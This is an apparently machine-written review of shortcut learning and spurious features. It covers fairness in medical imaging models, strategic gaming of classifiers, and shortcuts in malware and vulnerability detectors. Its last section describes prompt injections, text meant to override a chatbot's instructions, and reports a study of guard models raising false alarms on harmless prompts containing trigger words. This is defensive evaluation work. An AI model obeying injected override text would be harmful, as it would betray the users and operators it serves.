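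For the fourth step, the researchers fitted one curve to the sick patients and another to the healthy ones, each relating age to the chance of a positive prediction. If *b* is the change in the log-odds of a positive prediction for each extra year of age, the unfairness score *s* is:

$$s=\frac{|b_{\text{sick}}|+|b_{\text{healthy}}|}{2},\qquad\text{disparity per decade}=e^{10s}-1$$

A score of 0.01 corresponds to a disparity of 10.5% per decade of life, and 0.02 to 22.1%. Strictly, these are changes in odds, though Brown and colleagues describe them as changes in performance. The score also measures only steady trends with age, so a model that did worse for both the youngest and the oldest patients could score close to zero.

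A large age error means the model encodes little information about age. If models with larger age errors are fairer, the correlation between age error and unfairness is negative, which indicates a shortcut.

To check the test, the researchers changed the link between age and disease by dropping some patients from the training data. For example, dropping older patients without effusion and younger patients with it made the link stronger.

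| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Link removed | About zero | 0.116 | 0.22 |

The correlation was strongest where the researchers had strengthened the link and not significant where they had removed it, as expected if the test works. On the strengthened data, pushing the network to discard age roughly halved the disparity and slightly reduced accuracy. Training on the balanced data also made models fairer than training on the original data, without losing accuracy (an AUC of 0.883 against 0.882).

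The experiment also shows that how well a model encodes age is not enough to judge its fairness. Brown and colleagues compared models that encoded age about equally, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The average disparity per decade was 1.6% for models trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on the strengthened data.

They then applied the test to race, using a model that detects an enlarged heart in X-rays from the CheXpert collection. This time they measured encoding by how well a predictor could tell Black patients from white ones, so a higher number means more encoding and a shortcut should give a positive correlation. The correlation was 0.469, which suggests that encoding race made the models less fair. Some of the fairer models were as accurate as the original.

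Acne gave a different result. In the dermatology data, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those with other conditions. The model encoded age strongly and often missed acne in older patients. Its unfairness score was between 0.058 and 0.076, compared with an average of 0.038 for the effusion models on the strengthened data. But the correlation between age error and unfairness was only −0.177 (p = 0.07), and Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. But −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, so the acne result is better treated as inconclusive. The test is also designed only to detect a shortcut, so it doesn't measure how much of the unfairness the shortcut causes.

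### Erasing age, sex and race

Several studies from 2026 examine the same question in foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many images and then adapted to particular tasks. The researchers erase the directions that represent an attribute from the network's internal values and train a new classifier on what is left, rather than retraining the whole network.

Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, gives two possible explanations for a loss of accuracy after such erasure. The classifier may have used age as a shortcut, or the disease may change the image as ageing does. Glaucoma and ageing both alter the optic disc, so erasing age could also erase signs of glaucoma. To distinguish between these explanations, Sharma paired each sick patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. Age and sex can't help to identify the sick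 patient in such a pair, so a loss that persists must come from erasing signs of the disease. Sharma also erased directions based on randomly reassigned ages and sexes, and subtracted the loss this caused.

Erasing age and sex lowered AUC in all 12 combinations of model and disease, by up to 0.09. After matching, no loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest loss the test can reliably detect. Sharma concludes that every loss came from a shortcut. But when Sharma made diseased eyes look older to one model, erasure lowered AUC by 0.125 overall and by only 0.007 after matching, because the classifier recovered most of the missing information from related directions. The test could therefore miss a real overlap between disease and ageing.

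Sharma's results agree with Brown and colleagues' that a model that encodes more about an attribute doesn't necessarily rely on it more. On PAPILA, a small set of eye photographs, the model DINOv2 encoded less information about age than RETFound but lost more accuracy when Sharma erased that information. Further training can strengthen a shortcut without changing accuracy. After Sharma adapted RETFound to PAPILA, the correlation between age and the glaucoma score in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, while the AUC stayed at about 0.83. PAPILA's healthy patients are younger than its glaucoma patients, so training on it rewards this shortcut.

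Two other studies measured whether erasure reduces gaps between groups of patients, and their results seem to conflict. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models rank sick patients above healthy ones within each race group. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) measured underdiagnosis, which is how often a model calls sick patients healthy.

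| Study and model | What the researchers erased | Gap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, six models | Race | AUC, largest difference among four race groups | 0.071 | 0.070 |
| Kim and colleagues, six models | Two heart conditions | The same | 0.071 | 0.079 |
| Askari and Golnari, BiomedCLIP | Age, sex and race | Underdiagnosis, under 40 against 60 to 80 | 0.167 | 0.054 |
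| Askari and Golnari, BiomedCLIP | Age, sex and race | Underdiagnosis, 80 and over against 60 to 80 | −0.027 | 0.035 |
| Askari and Golnari, BiomedCLIP | Age, sex and race | Underdiagnosis, Black against white | 0.095 | 0.044 |
| Askari and Golnari, RAD-DINO | Age, sex and race | Underdiagnosis, under 40 against 60 to 80 | 0.136 | 0.101 |

After erasure, BiomedCLIP underdiagnosed younger patients much less relative to those aged 60 to 80, but patients over 80 went from slightly better off to slightly worse off. The change in the gap between Black and white patients was too uncertain to count as an improvement. These estimates come from only three training runs. In both studies, a small neural network could still recover sex almost perfectly from the erased values of at least one model, so a more flexible classifier might still use it.

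The different measures may explain much of the conflict. A model gives each patient a score and classifies the patient as sick if the score passes a threshold. If one group's scores are all higher, the model can rank patients within each group equally well and still raise more false alarms in that group. Erasing an attribute could remove this shift, changing the error rates without changing the ranking within each group.

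Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found the same distinction in 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of two hospitals, no model's ranking accuracy differed significantly between race groups, but false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at the first hospital and 54 at the second. In the median model at the first hospital, the race group with the most false alarms had 12 more per 100 healthy films than the group with the fewest. At the second hospital, the gap was 6. It rose to 21 when the researchers pooled patients from different hospitals, so differences between hospitals explained part of the apparent gap between races.

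The models may still have ranked some groups better than others, even though the differences weren't significant. At the first hospital the median AUC gap was 0.060, and a gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to count as significant, even before correction for multiple tests. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.046, because some group always comes out best and another worst. Kim and colleagues used films from the same hospital, so much of their 0.071 gap may also be due to chance, and erasure couldn't remove that part. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers check the threshold for each group before retraining a model, but they didn't test whether separate thresholds remove the differences.

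### Fair at one hospital, unfair at another

The largest study of whether fairness transfers is Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston to detect effusion, an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung or the absence of any finding. They then tested the models on five other datasets:

| Dataset | Place | Images | Share with effusion |
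|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (training) | Boston | 357,167 | 20.0% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 38.6% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 11.9% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | Not recorded |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 5.9% |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 7.5% |

On new films from Boston, the share of patients that ordinary models wrongly classified as healthy or free of a disease differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the cases reported. Brown and colleagues compared models trained on different data, so their findings don't conflict with these. Among models trained on the same data, those that encode an attribute more strongly may well be less fair, but the same amount of encoding can have very different effects in other data.

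Removing the shortcut worked well in Boston. For an enlarged heart, ordinary training left a gap of about 20 points between patients over 80 and those under 40. Group DRO closed the gap with little loss of accuracy. So did an adversarial method that penalises the network when a second network can identify the patient's group from the first network's internal values.

A model's accuracy in Boston was a good guide to its accuracy elsewhere, but its fairness was not. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere depended on the diagnosis and attribute. Models that were fairer in Boston were also fairer elsewhere for effusion and age (a correlation of 0.98), but tended to be less fair elsewhere for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race (−0.50). Of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute examined, five had negative correlations and three more had only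 weak positive ones.

A model can also become unfair because a new hospital affects one group more than another. For two groups *g* and *h* with error rate *L*, the gap at the new hospital is the old gap plus the difference between the two changes:

$$L_g^{\text{new}}-L_h^{\text{new}}=\big(L_g^{\text{old}}-L_h^{\text{old}}\big)+\big(L_g^{\text{new}}-L_g^{\text{old}}\big)-\big(L_h^{\text{new}}-L_h^{\text{old}}\big)$$

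One model trained at Stanford to recognise healthy films had almost no gap between women and men there (−0.1 points). In Boston, it wrongly called sick women healthy 3.9 points more often than at Stanford, and sick men 0.8 points more often. The difference between these increases accounts for nearly all of the 3.2-point gap in Boston. Nobody had repaired the model at Stanford, so this example shows how fairness can disappear at a new site but is not evidence that a repair causes the loss.

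Developers seldom have data from every hospital that will use their model, so Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model in advance. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, diagnosis and attribute, picking the model that encoded the least about the attribute led to smaller gaps elsewhere than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Strong encoding of the attribute is therefore a useful warning sign when choosing among models trained on the same data, but it doesn't prove that any one of them is unfair.

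Fairness in error rates also traded off against calibration. In a calibrated model, about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk have the condition. Among the models that recognise healthy films, those with smaller age gaps in error rates had larger age gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.85). A hospital that reads the scores as probabilities may therefore prefer a model with less equal error rates.

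### Distorting the images

Most of these repairs require the patients' demographic data. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, tried one that doesn't. They randomly rotated, slanted, shrank and warped X-rays, on the theory that a network can't use demographics as shortcuts if it has difficulty recognising them. They used 194,359 X-rays from 44,953 patients to train, validate and test models that detect ten findings.

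| Attribute | Fall in networks' ability to detect it | Error-rate disparity, original films | Error-rate disparity, distorted training films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 17% | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| Age | 16.4% | 0.208 | 0.179 |
| Sex | 0.6% | 0.027 | 0.021 |

The disparities fell by 5%, 14% and 22% respectively, while the models remained about as good at detecting disease. A hospital can also apply the distortions to new films without retraining the model. But the reductions are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the race disparity was 0.010 to 0.100 before the distortions and 0.007 to 0.097 after. Some other measures got worse, such as the difference in AUC between age groups, which rose from 0.114 to 0.125.

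The results also give only weak support to the theory behind the method. The disparity between the sexes fell by the largest percentage, even though networks could still identify sex almost perfectly in distorted films. Something else may have helped, such as the greater variety of training images. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate disparities.

A more recent alternative is to train on artificial X-rays. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (2026) reports AUC differences between race groups of 0.013 to 0.014 for two models trained this way, compared with 0.030 to 0.075 for models trained on real X-rays.

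### What deleting a feature can cost

Deleting a spurious feature can make a model less accurate, even if the remaining features fully determine the right answer. Khani and Liang (2020) prove this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for linear models with more features than training examples. For these models, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. The usual training methods find the set with the smallest sum of squares, and deleting a feature changes which set that is.

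In their example, three core features determine the target *y*, and also determine a spurious feature *s*:

$$y=2z_1+2z_2+2z_3,\qquad s=z_1+2z_2-2z_3$$

There is a single training example, with *z*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and the other two core features at zero, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Without *s*, the smallest weights that fit are 2 for *z*<sub>1</sub> and 0 for the rest, with a sum of squares of 4. With *s*, the model can give a weight of 1 to *z*<sub>1</sub> and 1 to *s*, which brings the sum down to 2. Now suppose the model meets two new groups:

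| Group | *z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub>, *z*<sub>3</sub> | *s* | Correct answer | Prediction with *s* | Prediction without *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Q | 1, 0, 1 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Deleting *s* makes the model less accurate for group P and more accurate for group Q. The training example contained no information about *z*<sub>2</sub> or *z*<sub>3</sub>, so the model without *s* gives both zero weight. Using *s* is equivalent to giving them weights of 2 and −2, only the first of which is correct. The average squared error is 4 without *s*; with *s*, it is 16 times group Q's share of the cases. Deleting *s* therefore makes the model less accurate overall if more than three-quarters of the cases belong to P.

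The general rule has the same form. Let *w* be the weight on *s*, and let *u*<sub>y</sub> and *u*<sub>s</sub> be the parts of *y* and *s* that depend on variation absent from the training data. Deleting *s* increases a group's error exactly when:

$$w^2\,\mathbb{E}[u_s^2]<2w\,\mathbb{E}[u_y u_s]$$

𝔼 denotes the average over the cases in the group. For P, *u*<sub>y</sub> and *u*<sub>s</sub> are both 2, so the condition holds (4 < 8). For Q, *u*<sub>s</sub> is −2, so the condition fails. A developer usually can't check this condition, because it concerns variation that the training data don't contain.

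Khani and Liang also prove that deleting *s* isn't guaranteed to help, even when the data is balanced so that *s* and *y* are unrelated. Balancing worked for Brown and colleagues, but it may not work everywhere. Deleting one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another.

The researchers found similar effects in real data. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 CelebA portraits to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, and gave the network whether the person was wearing earrings as an extra input.

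| Group | Share of portraits | Accuracy with the earring feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Deleting the feature lowered overall accuracy by one point. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 62 points to 26, partly because the best group lost 11 points. This is an improvement if the goal is equal error rates, but people who wear both are worse off. On online comments, hiding words such as "gay" made the model 19 points more accurate on harmless comments containing that word but 40 points less accurate on toxic ones. Biased labels may explain some of that loss, since the human raters had marked the comment "username is gay" as toxic.

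More varied training data reduces the problem. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. The Stanford AI Lab explains in its summary of the work that accuracy can also fall because the core features are too noisy to be sufficient or because removing the spurious feature damages them. Better measurements help reduce the noise, and more careful deletion helps avoid the damage.

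In medicine, the removed information may be useful. *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* (2026) reports that adversarially removing demographic information gave the lowest accuracy of the fairness methods it compared on heart recordings. It proposes giving the model the patient's sex and age as explicit inputs and penalising unequal errors during training.

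### Unfairness without a shortcut

A model can be unfair even if it relies on no shortcut. Brown and colleagues note that the same condition can look different in different groups. For example, women with hereditary hair loss usually lose hair in a different pattern from men. If the training data contain few women with the condition, a model may miss it in women because it had too few examples to learn from. Poorer images or more missing data in one group can have the same effect. Removing the model's information about sex would solve neither problem, but collecting more examples or better images might.

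Small samples also make a group's error rates unreliable. Shortcut testing depends on these rates, so it can give misleading results when a group is small.

Biased labels are harder to detect because they can make an unfair model look fair. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) describes a widely used American algorithm that selected patients for extra care and underestimated Black patients' needs because it used healthcare costs as a measure of illness. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups are seriously ill, but one group receives less care, so only 60 of its sick members have costs high enough to be labelled ill. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly has an error rate of zero in both groups, yet it overlooks 40 sick people in one of them. Shortcut testing would find no unfairness to explain, because it calculates error rates from the same labels. In the real case,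 replacing cost with a better measure of illness substantially increased the share of Black patients selected for extra care.

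## Do spurious features give attackers an opening?

A spurious feature gives attackers an opening if a model relies on it and they can change it cheaply. Suppose 100 people apply for a loan and 50 of them would repay it. Of these 50, 45 hold a cheap online certificate in personal finance, and so do 5 of the others. The certificate doesn't make anyone more likely to repay, but careful people tend to have one. A lender who approves only certificate holders makes the right decision about 90 of the 100 applicants. The rule stops working once applicants learn of it:

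| | Holders among the 50 who would repay | Holders among the 50 who would not | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts to the rule | 45 | 5 | 90 |
| Everyone buys a certificate | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only people who would not repay buy one | 45 | 50 | 45 |

In the last row, the lender would do better to approve everyone.

A rule based on income looks safer, because an applicant who earns more in order to qualify also becomes more likely to repay. Critics of spurious features conclude that if people have a reason to manipulate a model, it should rely only on causes. Whether they are right depends on how much effort or money each change takes and on whether people change the cause itself or only the record of it.

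### Gaming and improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the standard definitions. They first describe how people react to a rule *f*. A person with features *x* chooses the change *a* that gives the highest score after subtracting its cost *c*:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\ \big[f(x+a)-c(a;x)\big]$$

A causal graph then determines what the change does to the true outcome *Y*. The improvement that the rule encourages is the average effect on that outcome:

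$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y\text{ after people react to }f\big]-\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

The rule encourages improvement if *I*(*f*) is above zero and gaming otherwise. When everyone buys a certificate, 50 of the 100 applicants would still repay, so *I*(*f*) is zero. If a rule based on income led ten people who would have defaulted to earn more and repay, *I*(*f*) would be 0.10.

The same action can be gaming in one situation and improvement in another. Miller and colleagues imagine a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who do more of it improve. If good engineers simply tend to contribute more, the extra work changes the company's prediction but not the applicants' skill. Contributions and skill could be equally correlated in both cases, so the company can't tell from the correlation whether it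 will reward improvement or gaming. Intuition isn't reliable either. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't raise productivity, even though it sounds as if it would.

Designing rules that encourage improvement is provably as hard as discovering which features cause which. In a simple version of the argument, suppose a procedure finds such a rule whenever one exists. A researcher could give it a problem in which people can change only one feature. If it finds a rule that leads to improvement, that feature must affect the outcome. Repeating this for every feature would reveal which ones affect the outcome, so the procedure can also be used to answer a causal question.

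Checking whether a rule uses causal features isn't enough to tell whether it encourages improvement. In another of their examples, a cause *X* raises the outcome *Y*, which raises a third feature *Z*, and the rule scores people only on *Z*. People will raise *Z* alone, without improving *Y*, unless raising *X* and *Z* together is easier. In that case they raise both, and *Y* improves even though the rule doesn't use *X*. Exams often work this way. Marks don't cause knowledge, but for many students learning the material is the easiest way to get a better mark.

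### Perfect accuracy after people adapt

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (May 2026) prove in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* that, under certain conditions, a rule that uses only causal features makes no errors once people have reacted to it. In their setup, the outcome depends on causal features and a hidden factor, and the spurious features correlate with the outcome only because the hidden factor influences both.

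Suppose borrowers repay if their income plus any family help is at least $30,000. Family help is either zero or $10,000, and the lender can't see it. Everyone who earns $30,000 or more repays, and nobody who earns less than $20,000 does. Between $20,000 and $30,000, repayment depends on whether the family helps, so Góis and colleagues would call this range ambiguous.

The lender approves everyone with an income of at least $30,000. At first this wrongly rejects people in the ambiguous range who have family help. But suppose applicants value the loan enough to raise their income by up to $10,000 to get it. Everyone in the ambiguous range then moves up to $30,000 and repays. People who earn less than $20,000 can't reach the threshold, and the lender is right to reject them. If applicants can raise their income by $15,000, more of them reach the threshold, and they all repay too. If they can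 raise it by only $5,000, the lender still wrongly rejects people with family help who earn between $20,000 and $25,000.

In general, if δ is the most that people will spend on changing their features, there is a threshold *e* and a causal rule for which:

$$P\big(\text{decision}\neq\text{outcome, after people adapt}\big)=0\quad\text{for every }\delta\ge e$$

The proof needs these assumptions:

- The causal features and the hidden factor fully determine the outcome, with no element of chance.
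- Anyone in the ambiguous range can leave it through a change of limited size.
- The score behind the outcome varies smoothly with the causal features, and raising a given feature never helps some people and harms others.
- The cost of a change is its size, by one of the standard measures of distance.

These conditions are hard to meet. Illness or job loss can make any borrower default, whatever their income was. Góis and colleagues themselves list the limited ambiguous range and the manageable effort as limitations.

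They also prove a weaker result for outcomes that involve chance. The causal model's average loss after people adapt can't exceed a fixed limit, *H*(*U*) + *H*(*Y*|*X*), where *H* measures uncertainty, *U* is the hidden factor, *X* stands for the features and *Y* is the outcome. A model that also uses spurious features has no such limit. It starts with an advantage because those features contain information about the hidden factor, but people can change them until the model's predictions are badly wrong.

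This limit holds only if the hidden factor does not influence the causal features. Góis and colleagues give socioeconomic status as an example of a hidden factor, and it probably affects both income and education. If so, the link between income and repayment could change when people raise their incomes.

In simulations, the best rule gave the spurious feature some weight when people could make only small changes, but that weight fell to zero as larger changes became possible. When people could make larger changes than the rule's designers had expected, the rule that used both features made more errors, while the causal rule kept its accuracy.

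Fewer applicants qualify under the stricter rule, so those who care only about getting the loan are worse off. Góis and colleagues show that applicants as a whole can still benefit if defaulting would harm them enough.

### Why attackers cause larger shifts

The minimax guarantee for causal predictors matters most when shifts are large, and the natural shifts in Nastl and Hardt's tests were probably too mild for it to help. Nobody in those tests was trying to make the model fail, whereas an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage, makes it as large as necessary and may try again if it doesn't work. A recession might reduce the number of certificate holders among good borrowers from 45 to 40, but people who want loans they won't repay can all buy a certificate in the same week. Góis and colleagues similarly note that malicious or highly motivated applicants may go further than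 anyone in the historical data.

However, the guarantee covers only real changes to the causes. An applicant who overstates their income changes the lender's record without becoming more likely to repay. By the strict definition, the recorded figure isn't a causal feature, since changing it doesn't affect the outcome. A lender may believe that the model uses a cause when it actually uses an easily altered measurement of that cause.

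### What a change costs

An attacker cares about how much a change costs and how much it improves the prediction. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, work this out for a linear score with weights β. If changing feature *j* by one unit costs *c*<sub>j</sub>, a person with a limited budget spends all of it on the feature *k* with the most weight per unit of cost:

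$$k=\arg\max_{j}\ \frac{|\beta_j|}{c_j}$$

The formula contains no term for whether the feature is causal. Suppose a lender's score uses four features, and the costs include effort and the risk of getting caught:

| Feature | Relation to repayment | Points gained | Cost of the change | Points per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online certificate | Spurious | 20 | $50 | 40 |
| University degree | Spurious | 20 | $20,000 | 0.1 |
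| Income as the applicant states it | Measures a cause | 30 | $10 | 300 |
| Income as the tax office confirms it | Measures a cause | 30 | $3,000 | 1 |

The applicant's stated income is the easiest feature to exploit, even though income is a cause of repayment. The degree is spurious but the hardest to exploit, because few people would take a degree just to get a loan. The lender may have other reasons not to use the degree, such as fairness, but checking the stated income with the tax office would improve security more than removing the degree would.

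Deleting features can even make an attack easier. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) warn in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that a model that relies on only a few features may be easier to evade than one whose designers spread its weights with attacks in mind. If the lender dropped both spurious features and kept only the stated income, that one figure would decide every application.

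Regular retraining is another defence against gaming. Once everyone has a certificate, only half the holders repay, so a retrained model gives it no weight. People then change whichever feature now raises their score most, and the results show whether that feature affects repayment. Bechavod and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, a learner who repeatedly refits the weights eventually estimates every feature's true effect accurately. In their example, a university notices that the parents of successful students drove certain cars to the visit day. If the university rewarded the cars, families would rent them, the link with success would weaken, and the next admissions formula would give cars less weight.

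The proof assumes that people really change their features. Bechavod and colleagues contrast studying for an exam with cheating on it, and cheating never reveals whether knowledge matters. Similarly, if applicants misstate their incomes, the lender may learn from retraining to distrust the statements, but not how real income affects the outcome. The lender also loses money on each round of gaming until enough loans have ended to reveal the problem.

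### Shortcuts in security research

Security software is a good test of the argument that spurious features help attackers, since its developers should expect attacks. Most of the evidence shows that models rely on doubtful features, or that doing so would improve their performance on the data, but it seldom shows that anyone has exploited this.

Arp and colleagues looked for ten common mistakes in 30 papers from the field's four leading conferences and found at least three in every paper. Spurious correlations were clearly present in 20% of the papers. The true figure may be higher, because the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt and couldn't judge papers that didn't try to explain a model's decisions. More than half of the papers also failed, at least in part, to consider how someone might attack the model itself.

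The researchers then examined four tasks more closely:

| Task | Possible shortcut | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting Android malware | The web address of Google's app store | It was among the five features that most strongly indicated a harmless app |
| Finding flaws in source code | The sizes of memory buffers | Of 116 snippets with a buffer size of 32, 115 had no flaw |
| Identifying a program's author | Template code that the program never uses | Accuracy fell by 48% when the researchers removed it from the test files |
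| Detecting network intrusions | The volume of traffic | A simple rule based on packet counts beat a set of neural networks |

The malware data combined harmless apps from Google's store with malicious ones from Chinese stores, so a model could score well by recognising the store. When all the apps came from Google's store, the share of malware that one detector caught fell from 96% to 85%, while its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. Malware that gets into Google's store may be harder to recognise anyway, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop. The prominence of the web address is more direct evidence that the detector relied on the shortcut.

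The authorship result is the strongest of the four because the researchers removed only the unused code. The data came from a programming contest, where entrants reuse personal templates to save time. After retraining on files without this code, the two methods were only 6% and 7% less accurate than before. The methods could identify authors by their style, but the templates had been easier to learn. Both the web address and the unused code are also easy to change, because neither affects what a program does.

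### Padding and timestamps in Windows files

In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) measured how much two malware detectors, MalConv and BBDNN, depend on parts of a Windows program that should be irrelevant. Both detectors read a file's raw bytes. They applied integrated gradients to 210 malicious and 210 harmless files and calculated the share of total attribution that fell on each part of the file. These parts include the compiled code, which contains the program's instructions, the padding, which is unused space the compiler leaves between sections, and the old header, which remains only for compatibility with DOS.

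| Detector and files | Compiled code | Padding | Old header |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, harmless | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| MalConv, malicious | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| BBDNN, harmless | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| BBDNN, malicious | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The code received about half the attribution in every row, but the padding received far more in harmless files than in malicious ones. This could be a weakness, since the padding has no function and is therefore easy to change. But all the harmless files came from a fresh installation of Windows 11, so the difference may partly reflect how Microsoft builds its software. The study is also small, and Perasso and colleagues didn't alter the padding to see whether the detectors' outputs changed.

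Timestamps are a clearer example of a feature that attackers manipulate. A Windows program records when its developers compiled it, but nothing ensures that the date is accurate. *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026), a study from the security company CrowdStrike, cites a catalogue that documents more than a dozen hacking groups and over 40 malware families falsifying file times. Attackers do this to hide when they were active or to make a file resemble those around it.

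A developer might therefore expect a false timestamp to be a good sign of malware. Raff and Kapoor tested this on EMBER2024, a collection of about 2.9 million Windows programs. They counted a timestamp as clearly false if it was zero, before 1995, in 2030 or later, more than a day after the file first appeared, or shared by at least 1,000 files.

| Files | Clearly bad among harmless files | Clearly bad among malicious files |
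|---|---|---|
| Training | 24.2% | 45.4% |
| Test | 32.6% | 47.9% |

Harmless files often have bad timestamps for ordinary reasons. For instance, some developers replace the date with a fixed marker so that building the same program twice gives an identical file. In the test files, half of which were malicious, a rule that treated every bad timestamp as a sign of malware would be right only 58% of the time and would wrongly flag a third of the harmless files.

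Raff and Kapoor found little sign that whatever accompanies bad timestamps influences the scores of existing malware detectors. They trained a separate model to recognise bad timestamps from the rest of the file and calculated how much each family of features contributed to its answers. They then correlated these contributions with the scores of three malware detectors, using all files, only harmless files and only malicious files. This gave nine correlations per family, which ranged from negative to positive for every family but one.

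The result is reassuring but limited. The correlations varied widely, and the comparison was meant to check that the timestamp model hadn't become another malware detector, not to fully audit the three detectors. Those detectors also receive the timestamp as an input, so a more direct test would alter only the timestamp and check whether a detector's score changes.

### Finding flaws in source code

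The largest drop in performance occurs in models that detect vulnerabilities, the program flaws that attackers exploit. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, examined BigVul, a popular dataset for training and testing these models. By an earlier estimate, only 25% of the functions labeled vulnerable in BigVul are vulnerable. Exact copies of 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions appeared in the training data. Because the data is usually split at random into training and test sets, a model could also train on the repaired version of a function and be tested on the older, vulnerable version.

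The researchers built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, by removing duplicates, labelling functions more carefully and testing only on code newer than the training code. The table shows the results for StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model. F1 combines the share of vulnerable functions the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. The last column is based on pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text.

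| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Accuracy | Both functions in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.3% | 96.2% | 35.2% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.1% | 97.1% | 0.9% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.1% | 97.0% | 2.3% |

Accuracy hides the collapse because only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test functions are vulnerable. A model that called every function safe would be 97.3% accurate.

Ding and colleagues conclude from the pairs that the models rely too much on patterns in the text and don't understand what makes code unsafe. That may be right, but the fall in F1 has several possible causes. One is that the models had memorised duplicates, which is different from relying on a spurious feature. The pairs aren't conclusive either. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 called both functions safe in 88% of them, but a model that seldom gives warnings would do the same.

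Editing the code gives better evidence that a model relies on spurious features. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a study by Ullah and colleagues in which trivial renaming changed GPT-4's verdict in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four. Neither change should affect whether the original code is vulnerable.

Newer results are much better than the earlier 3%. *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.94 on BigVul for two small models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, and 0.74 and 0.77 on PrimeVul. The same models scored only about 0.21 on PrimeVul in the 2024 study, so the two studies probably differ in set-up, perhaps in how common vulnerable functions are in the test, which strongly affects F1. Ghanem reports that in the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American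 defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities without human help, as well as 18 unknown ones in real software. The 2024 result is therefore best read as a warning about flawed test data, because it is weak evidence of what current systems can do.

### False alarms from suspicious words

Relying on spurious features can also harm users who aren't attackers. Guard models screen users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers. Among other things, they are meant to catch prompt injections, which are text meant to override the chatbot's instructions. Certain words are common in these attacks but also appear in ordinary requests.

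Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested guard models on harmless prompts that contained one, two or three such trigger words, so every alarm was false. The table gives the share of prompts that caused a false alarm, with the number of prompts in brackets.

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% (2) | 5.31% (6) | 10.62% (12) |
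| Qwen3Guard | 0% (0) | 0.88% (1) | 3.54% (4) |
| WildGuard | 0.88% (1) | 0.88% (1) | 2.65% (3) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 2.65% (3) |
| ShieldGemma | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |

The pattern suggests that some models treat the words themselves as evidence of an attack. However, each column has only about 113 prompts, and only Granite Guardian's increase is large enough to be fairly convincing. The three columns also contain different prompts, so something other than the number of trigger words could contribute to the pattern.

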